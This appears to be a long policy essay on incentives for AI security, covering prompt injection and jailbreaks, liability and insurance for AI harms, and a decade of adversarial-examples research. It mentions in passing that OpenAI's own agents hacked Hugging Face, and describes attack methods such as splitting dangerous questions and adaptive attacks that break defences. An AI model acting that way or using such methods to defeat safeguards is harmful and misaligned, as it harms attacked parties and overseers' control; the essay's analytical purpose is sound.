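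When banks block AI agents, AI companies also have a commercial reason to make them more resistant to attack, since an agent that can't make payments is worth less. But this incentive is weaker than it could be, because banks have trouble telling one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that has gone wrong, according to a senior bank official. If a bank blocks all agents alike, the company that makes the most resistant one gains nothing from the extra work. This is Akerlof's used-car problem again, and giving agents a trustworthy way to identify themselves might improve security as much as a further fall in attack rates.

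Households can also set their own limits on agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to give agents read-only access, or a separate bank account with a small balance. A misled agent can't spend more than that account holds, however sophisticated the attack.

### How much carries over to jailbreaks

Customers who pay for resistance to prompt injection might also indirectly fund resistance to jailbreaks. But the two problems differ in whom the model should trust. A model that always obeyed its user and ignored instructions from anyone else would resist every injection but wouldn't resist jailbreaks. In a conversation with RedMonk, Willison says people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security against attacks that leak data or misuse tools.

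Design-level defences against prompt injection therefore work poorly when the user is the attacker. CaMeL trusts the user's request and builds its plan from it, so a user who asks for help with a weapon gets a plan for that. Confirmation requests are useless when the attacker is the one approving them. Limits on actions can help where the harm requires an action. For example, an agent without access to outside networks can't attack a hospital's computers, whoever gives the order. With biological weapons, the text of the answer may itself be dangerous, and limits on actions such as sending emails don't prevent the user from reading it.

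Firms also face an easier trade-off with injections than with jailbreaks. A stricter jailbreak filter turns away vaccine researchers, but users seldom lose anything when an assistant ignores a command in a stranger's email. Attackers often can't see why an injection failed, so it is harder for them to learn from failed injections than from refused jailbreaks.

The tools for finding attacks carry over much better. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to produce both injections and jailbreaks. Astra resisted both better than its predecessor did, including jailbreaks from attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But OpenAI trained Astra against both, so the results don't show how much the injection training helped with jailbreaks.

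A model's resistance to injections is also a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, yet it was ten times as vulnerable to injections as Claude Opus 5, another model from Fable's developer. In OpenAI's August tests, Sol failed on only about 0.05% of *direct* injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules. Jailbreaks also come from the user, but UK AISI had jailbroken Sol before its launch.

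Suppose a company spends $50 million on an automated attacker because business customers want safe email assistants, and could adapt it to weapons-related jailbreaks for another $5 million. Those customers would have unintentionally covered ten-elevenths of the cost. But the company would still need specialists who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and would have to accept the false refusals that follow, and buyers of email assistants give it no reason to do either.

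## Whether liability and insurance raise the standard

A hospital that criminals attack with a jailbroken model has no subscription to cancel, as a business unhappy with its email assistant does, but it may be able to sue the model's developer. If the hospital wins, the developer has to pay for harm it could otherwise have ignored. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless developers more. If liability and insurance both worked well, premise 3 would be false.

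### Two rules for the same loss

In the earlier worked example, a breach costs the firm $200 million and everyone together $20 billion. The firm spends $9 million on security, although $99 million would be best for everyone together. Suppose victims can always sue and the firm can always pay. Under *strict liability*, the firm must compensate victims whenever its product causes the harm, however careful it was. It would then bear the whole $20 billion, so it would spend $99 million.

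Under a *negligence* rule, the firm owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts set reasonable care at $99 million of spending, the firm will spend that much, because this frees it from liability. But a judge doesn't know the breach function, and courts often look at what other firms in the industry do. If rivals typically spend $30 million, a firm that matches them may avoid liability. At that level of spending, the chance of a breach is 1.6% and the expected loss to others is about $320 million, which nobody compensates.

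Negligence law will probably help most with the firms that are furthest behind. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires only defences that are public and already in use elsewhere, so someone harmed by a jailbreak that cost $58 to find could fairly easily argue that the developer had been careless. That would be much harder to argue against a company that had spent a million dollars searching for jailbreaks and missed one.

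Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide how much care is enough, and a firm has a reason to consider whether to release a model at all. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts already have a suitable category for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

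*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that strict liability would make many victims pay twice to insure the same injury, once through their own policies and again through higher prices that cover the developers' insurance. The extra safety might not be worth the added cost. This worry is reasonable for common accidents but matters less for catastrophes, which ordinary policies would hardly cover.

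Both rules are weaker if victims can't prove their cases. If only a tenth of the harm to others led to payment, the firm in the example would spend about $32 million. Proof is especially difficult after a jailbreak, because a court may decide that the criminal's act, rather than the developer's, was the legal cause of the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user could all share responsibility. Each has a reason to blame the others.

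### When the damage exceeds the company

Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 has no more incentive to avoid an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 than one that would make him liable for $30,000, since he would lose everything either way.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic could pay at most 16% of the damages. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if prevention costs them real money now.

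That conclusion is too strong, as Baker also argues. The company would still very much like to avoid losing $800 billion. With the breach function from the worked example, strict liability gives these results:

| Loss the company counts | Best spend | Remaining chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The full $5 trillion | $1.58 billion | 0.03% |
| The $800 billion it can lose | $631 million | 0.08% |

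Because the company's possible losses are capped, it leaves the risk about two and a half times as high as it should be, but it still has a substantial incentive to reduce that risk.

Baker's own assumptions make the gap wider. He assumes that $400 billion in damages would bankrupt the company, because much of its market value would vanish in a crisis, and that the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 before any safety spending. He also assumes that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The company then spends $13.3 million, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million. Spending the additional $22 million would cut society's expected loss from about $109 million to $8.7 million, so the cap leaves the risk 12.5 times too high. The size of this effect depends on how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish, which nobody has measured for AI catastrophes.

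Because of the cap, a company that would go bankrupt at $800 billion gains nothing financially by reducing a $5 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one. It still has a reason to prevent attacks, but much less reason to pay for measures that limit the damage once a huge attack has begun, such as a fast way to warn victims.

Shavell found that when a company's assets are limited, a negligence rule often works better than strict liability. Suppose courts correctly set reasonable care at $1.58 billion of spending on precautions. A company worth $800 billion would do best to ignore that standard and spend $631 million, because this plus its expected liability comes to $1.26 billion, less than the cost of complying. But a company worth more than $1.25 trillion, a quarter of the possible damage, would do best to comply. Under strict liability, a company just above that threshold would spend only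 half as much. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of almost exactly $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

The advantage is fragile because it depends on a court knowing the right standard. Shavell also treats care as a non-monetary effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money. The limit on what a company can pay applies under either rule.

### Collecting before the disaster

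Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts collect some of the damages for an AI catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages based on the risk it took. Suppose a court finds that one in 1,000 incidents of a certain kind would turn into a $5 trillion disaster. If the company could pay only $800 billion of that, it would owe a thousandth of the $4.2 trillion shortfall, or $4.2 billion, for each near miss.

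This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, because the company pays while it still can. Its main weakness is that the award depends on an estimated probability. If the company's expert puts it at one in 100,000, the award falls to $42 million, and a jury has little basis for choosing between the competing estimates. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of real harm, that would limit punitive damages to roughly $90 million.

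Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, so outsiders can't count on spotting such incidents themselves.

The nuclear industry also faced potential losses larger than any operator could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers together cover about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any costs beyond that.

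Reddy, a blogger, presents nuclear power as an industry in which liability and insurance improved safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, US reactor operators share the cost of a major accident, which gives each a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. But the Act caps the industry's liability far below the cost of a worst-case accident. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at around $200 billion. Federal inspectors can also close an unsafe plant, so it is hard to say how much of the safety record comes from insurance.

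A proposal in Lawfare would extend the shared layer by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Attackers can turn to the weakest model on the market. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to pay for a disaster caused by a careless rival, they would have a reason to share defences with it or to push for rules that bind it. They could also reasonably object to paying for a competitor whose decisions they don't control.

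### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. If a hacker exploited the defect, that doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

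That last rule matters for prompt injection, where the injured person did nothing wrong. It is less clear how the directive will apply to jailbreaks. UK AISI has broken every model it tested, so a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect a model that resists experts. The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the costs of the July attack.

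American law is developing case by case. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including some that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided how much care would have been enough.

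In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an early case about a hallucination. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and Walters had not shown that it was careless. If a warning is enough to avoid liability, a company has less reason to spend money on reducing errors, since warnings cost nearly nothing.

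The insurer Nippon Life's March 2026 suit against OpenAI comes closer to third-party harm. According to reddogsecurity's *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a former beneficiary used ChatGPT to draft 44 legal motions that cited invented decisions, and the insurer spent about $300,000 responding to them. It is seeking $10.3 million. If it wins close to that amount, hallucinations will cost OpenAI money even when its own customer is satisfied.

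None of these cases involved an attacker who defeated a safeguard against weapons or hacking. Liability could discourage companies from monitoring, unless the law also penalises them for failing to monitor. Eight months before a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI suspended the killer's account but decided that what it had seen did not meet its threshold for telling the authorities. Monitoring like Greenblatt's would give a company many more such warnings, and plaintiffs could cite any that it failed to act on.

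State laws on frontier AI put little financial pressure on developers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but caps financial penalties at $1 million. That would hardly affect a firm choosing between spending $9 million and $99 million on security. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed frontier AI laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

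Some proposals would replace liability with inspection. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. California's SB 813 started from a similar idea in 2025. This protection removes the liability that would make a company pay for jailbreaks, so it improves safety only if certifiers require stronger safeguards than the threat of lawsuits would have produced.

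Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that certifiers will be strict, because the firms they assess would pay them. He compares them to credit-rating agencies, and Anderson's experience with the Common Criteria supports his doubt. Stout prefers clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for customers who want the most dangerous capabilities.

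The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September provides for internal and external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October that would make it easier to sue AI developers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what they will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

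*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, relies much more on inspection than on lawsuits. Within six months, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities. Civil liability appears only in the part on military and intelligence uses, where companies could be liable if they knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems.

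This is narrower than ordinary negligence, because a company that was merely careless would not be liable. The hazard levels could still strengthen lawsuits of every kind, because a judge who now has to guess what reasonable care means could compare a company's safeguards with the published list.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, and they were not very hopeful about any of them. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and mandatory audits and standards among the least.

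### How insurers price a risk, or refuse it

An insurer sets its price by adding expenses and profit to the expected loss. If a policy pays up to $50 million and the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If better testing would lower the chance to 0.6%, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $200,000, which gives the customer a reason to buy the testing. The insurer can also make protections a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the customer switched them off.

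This works only if the insurer can estimate the chance of a loss and check the precautions. If its estimates for an AI agent range from 0.1% to 10%, the fair price could be anything from $50,000 to $5 million. Many claims may also arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each insure an agent for $1 million, with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all run on the same model and fail together, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but a small insurer could survive only the first.

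An insurer's simplest response is an *exclusion*. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to the general liability policies businesses routinely buy. Several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. Unless AI companies paid for such a backstop in proportion to their risks, it would further weaken their incentives to reduce those risks.

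Specialist policies exist, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers AI model errors for up to $50 million, which is 0.001% of Ball's $5 trillion. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in describing a large unmet demand, but a senior executive at the broker Marsh also says there is too little capacity.

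Shavell's theory suggests that companies would not insure against the largest losses even if they could. A company worth $800 billion that bought $5 trillion of cover would spend 84% of the premium on damages it could not have paid itself. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since companies have little reason to insure against harm that nobody can make them pay for.

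### AIUC-1 and the insurer's own stake

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, has tried to solve the problem of checking precautions with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines written policies with technical tests. At least every three months, outside testers must attack the agent and check it for harmful outputs, hallucinations and unsafe use of tools. Insurers can use the results to set premiums.

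A certificate from people who have tried to break the product helps a business choose a customer-service agent. It partly solves Akerlof's used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. An insurer that would lose money on a bad agent also has more reason to assess it accurately than an evaluator who earns the same fee however the agent performs.

But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, just as a developer's stop at its assets. With $50 million at stake and a 1% chance of a claim, Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit implies that the insurer should spend no more than $185,000 a year on preventing that claim. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 cost perhaps five times as much and still missed some. An insurer can spread the cost of testing one model over many policies, but it has no financial reason to look for weaknesses whose damage none of those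 policies would cover.

Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which one of AIUC's founders co-wrote, gives more hopeful precedents. Insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they founded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. The article links the institute's work to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, although better roads, medicine and safety laws must explain much of the fall. Fires and car crashes also happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, whereas insurers have no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics.

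The Institute for Law & AI has published a more general argument in insurers' favour. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours, but she gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers the whole street gains whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has a reason to pay for protection that no single homeowner would buy. By the same logic, an insurer whose thousands of customers might be attacked by hackers should care about jailbreaks of models it doesn't insure. But it would need influence over the developers of those models, and at present it has very little.

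### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test, since insurers have covered hacking for more than two decades. Early policies did little to reward good security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, who analyzed more than 200 policies filed with American regulators, reported in 2019 that the size of the customer's business affected the price more than any particular security measure did.

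Insurers also learned less from attacks than one might expect. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often run the response to a breach and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victim's opponents could use the report in court. Liability can thus deprive insurers of some of the evidence they need. AI companies facing lawsuits over a jailbreak would have the same reason to keep their findings vague.

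After ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised prices and began to demand specific protections, especially multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This probably improved security at many ordinary businesses. The losses were frequent, the precaution was cheap and an insurer could easily check whether a customer had it.

Insurers responded to the most powerful attackers by withdrawing cover. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies. In RAND's terms, insurers helped to raise defences against criminals but not against the top-priority operations of foreign states.

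AI insurance seems likely to divide in the same way. Agents that delete customers' files or leak invoices produce a steady stream of claims that insurers can learn from, so insurers may well raise reliability and resistance to ordinary prompt injection above what buyers alone would demand. For a jailbreak that contributes to an epidemic, insurers have no claims history, no easy way to check the precautions, and strong reasons to exclude it from coverage. Premise 3 looks weak for the first kind of harm and fairly strong for the second.

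Making insurance compulsory would only partly change this. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, but to weaken it when they can't, because the policyholder no longer bears the loss. Insurers can easily check for multi-factor login, but Brundage (2026) notes that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

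Better estimates of the largest losses would help even if nobody sold a policy against them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for severe AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The return investors demanded would be a rough public estimate of the risk, since they know no more than insurers about how often attackers succeed.

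Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an insurer owned jointly by the AI companies. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The members know far more about one another's safeguards than Munich Re does, and each would pay for the others' mistakes. American nuclear operators have a mutual insurer like this, which takes account of the ratings an industry body gives each plant after inspecting it. But an AI mutual would also have a limit on its coverage, which its members would set together.

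## What a decade of adversarial-examples research bought

Dattani's mutual would pool its members' money for safety research, which assumes, as premise 4 does, that research money can buy safety. The longest record of what such money achieves comes from work on *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) get them wrong. Most of this work concerns images, and much of it had little to do with selling a product. For example, the funders of *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the field's best-known leaderboard, include the German research ministry, the US National Science Foundation and the research offices of the US Army and Navy.

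By 2021 researchers had published more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. If each cost $100,000 in salaries and computing, which is only a guess, the total was about $300 million.

### From ostriches to a training method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a neural network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. People could hardly see the changes, but the network labelled one altered photograph after another "ostrich".

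How the changes were chosen mattered more than their size. One network read every handwritten digit correctly after researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It misread every digit after deliberate changes that averaged only 0.058. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so an attacker could develop such images using their own network.

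*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, and a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If someone nudges every number up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects cancel. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every nudge moves the total the same way, and the weights are of equal size, the total typically moves about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072).

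Both groups also found that networks trained on adversarial examples made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. If that had held for harder pictures, customers who wanted accuracy would have paid for robustness without meaning to.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this practice, known as *adversarial training*, a precise goal:

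min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. E is an average over all pictures. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the usual test on small pictures, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that does the most harm. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the network until even the worst change does little harm. In practice, a computer alternates between the two tasks, attacking a batch of pictures and then training the network on the altered versions before moving on to the next batch.

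Computing the inner maximum exactly could prove that no permitted change fools the network, if the value were low enough, but this is impractical for large networks. Mądry and colleagues instead approximated it with an attack that takes many small steps in the most harmful direction. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures, and it kept reaching about the same level of harm. They therefore conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better.

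Their network withstood the attack on 46% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack theirs. The conjecture has proved much more accurate than that forecast. RobustBench now scores their network at 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by only about two points.

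### Defences that failed under a second look

Few other early defences held up as well. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked largely by hiding the direction in which an attacker should search, without removing the adversarial examples. The three researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke another thirteen defences, although their inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks.

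RobustBench lists four published defences that withstand attack on fewer than 2% of images. One of them scores 0.00%, the same as an undefended network.

These failures are easy to understand, because a weak attack and a strong defence produce the same result. A researcher who wants the defence to work has little reason to keep looking for a better attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) responded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a checklist for researchers, which includes using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds, and checking that each attack has run for long enough. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that gave researchers a common minimum test. Both are still in use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites the checklist and tests its models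 with AutoAttack.

A defence can pass a fixed test without being any stronger. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training, is an example. The table shows the share of pictures on which each of three networks withstood attack, with and without the add-on. CIFAR-100 is a harder collection with 100 categories.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, attack adapted to it |
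|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 in 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Best on CIFAR-10 in 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Best on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The add-on seemed to set a new record with each of the three networks under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack they all did slightly worse than they had without it. Although RobustBench corrected its ranking, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the score of the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

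### What a certificate covers

A proof would end this cycle of claims and refutations, at least for the attacks it covers. The best-known way to get one for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when the majority is large.

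If a share p of the copies give the winning answer, nobody can change that answer without moving the picture further than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. To measure how far a picture has moved, one squares the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root.

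This guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only for very small changes to an image. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 (about 1.73), which is already outside the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only some pictures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, the leading certified method of 2022, guaranteed correct answers for 77.8% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the permitted changes were three times as large, but still too small for people to see, the share fell to 54.6%. Without any attack, DensePure got 84% right, a level ordinary networks had reached four years earlier.

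Certificates against the 8-step changes in the usual CIFAR-10 test are weaker still. The only network on RobustBench's list with such a certificate is provably right on 32.24% of pictures, and gets only 44.73% right without an attack. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) adds that an attacker has to find only one route the defence leaves open.

### The CIFAR-10 record

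RobustBench tracks progress on one problem over most of a decade. The table gives the best score under the strongest known attack and the same network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Year | Pictures classified correctly under attack | Unaltered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
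| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The score rose by about 22 points in the first three years and about 8 in the next four. Since then it seems not to have changed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network first. Some recent work aims to train networks with less compute rather than to raise the record. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), from November, reports 50.45% on a small network, 0.46 points better than the best earlier fast method. The best RobustBench score on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

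Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas to predict how robustness grows with network size and with the number and quality of pictures. The formulas showed that the previous record-holder had used too large a network, and that one less than a third the size could beat it with the same amount of computation.

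Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robustness on the test, which involves recognising ten kinds of object in tiny photographs, would level off near 90% even with perfect artificial data and unlimited computing power. They estimated that people would score about the same, and that a network would need roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations to match them. That would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost around $1.3 trillion.

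They then asked why people would not score 100%. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 checked the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. A picture that started as a horse might now look like another animal, yet the test still accepted only "horse". Without these pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people would correctly identify every picture the network did. Still, invalid pictures seem to explain only about a quarter of the network's failures, which leaves a large gap between the network and people.

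### What robustness cost, and who wanted it

Training against a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. A more lasting drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with standard ones and found that the robust ones were less accurate on average on every benchmark. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks correctly classify an average of 93.65% of unaltered pictures, against 99.5% for the best standard network, so they make about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that difference comes from better designs among the standard networks. When Bunzel matched all the robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones still made about two and a half times as many mistakes.

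A customer who is never attacked would notice only the extra mistakes. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of two points of accuracy as a kind of insurance premium, but that a loss of ten might make the product unusable. This is an unusually clear case of premise 2, because more robustness makes the product visibly worse for ordinary users.

The people building such systems did not feel very threatened either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and considered the subject "futuristic".

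In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that the field's usual rules for attacks matched few real attackers. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, and has no reason to limit himself to changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. FAR.AI lists other attacks that the rules exclude, such as rotating a picture, sticking a patch on an object or picking an unusual photograph. It also cites evidence that defending a network against one kind of change can make it weaker against another.

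Defenders of the rules, which let an attacker change a picture only slightly, saw them as a minimum test and did not claim that they described real attacks. A network that fails under these limits will also fail when the attacker can do more, so passing the test was necessary for security but not sufficient. The test also let researchers compare their methods exactly.

### The same people, a harder problem

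Research on language models lacks that exactness. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, which remain unsolved. The paper's four authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the earlier defences, and two of the four work at Anthropic.

It's easy to check whether a picture of a cat has been classified as a cat, but "harmful" chatbot output has no formal definition. Attackers can also write anything they like to a chatbot, so researchers have no equivalent of the 8-step limit. With images, a computer can work out which tiny change to each pixel does the most damage. Text comes in whole words, so automated searches are close to guessing, and skilled people still find the worst attacks. Because defenders can't generate those attacks automatically,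 they can't train models against them.

Grading adds another source of error. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence is a filter that works much like the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have counted as harmful and score almost perfectly, even if harmful answers that both miss still get through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments on the same model.

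Rando and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image misclassifications, because a classifier has to tell cats from guacamole in every picture, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that a user can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept this for typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

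Rando and colleagues first published that judgement in February 2025, and for some kinds of misuse it now looks too gloomy. On biological requests, the time UK AISI's experts needed to get past the safeguards rose from minutes to hours, even though they were looking for the worst attack they could find. But Rando and colleagues are right that such results are hard to compare or repeat, and the old pattern has continued. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, showed that recent defences for language models also failed under adaptive attack.

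### What the money did buy

Nobody has built a general image classifier as robust as a person, so adversarial-examples research has failed if that was its goal. The other things it has produced have been more useful.

The most valuable result of this research is probably the habit of distrusting any defence that only its inventor has attacked. Companies now hire outsiders to break their safeguards, and publish results for attackers who get many attempts. The MeanSparse scores and the October 2025 finding show that this habit isn't always followed, but a buyer who knows about it can ask the right questions.

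The field also trained people who later worked on commercial systems. Kolter later co-founded Gray Swan, whose tests several AI companies now use. Edoardo Debenedetti studied whether more computing power would make image classifiers robust before helping design CaMeL, which doesn't rely on a robust model. Such people might have entered AI security anyway, so a funder can't take full credit for them.

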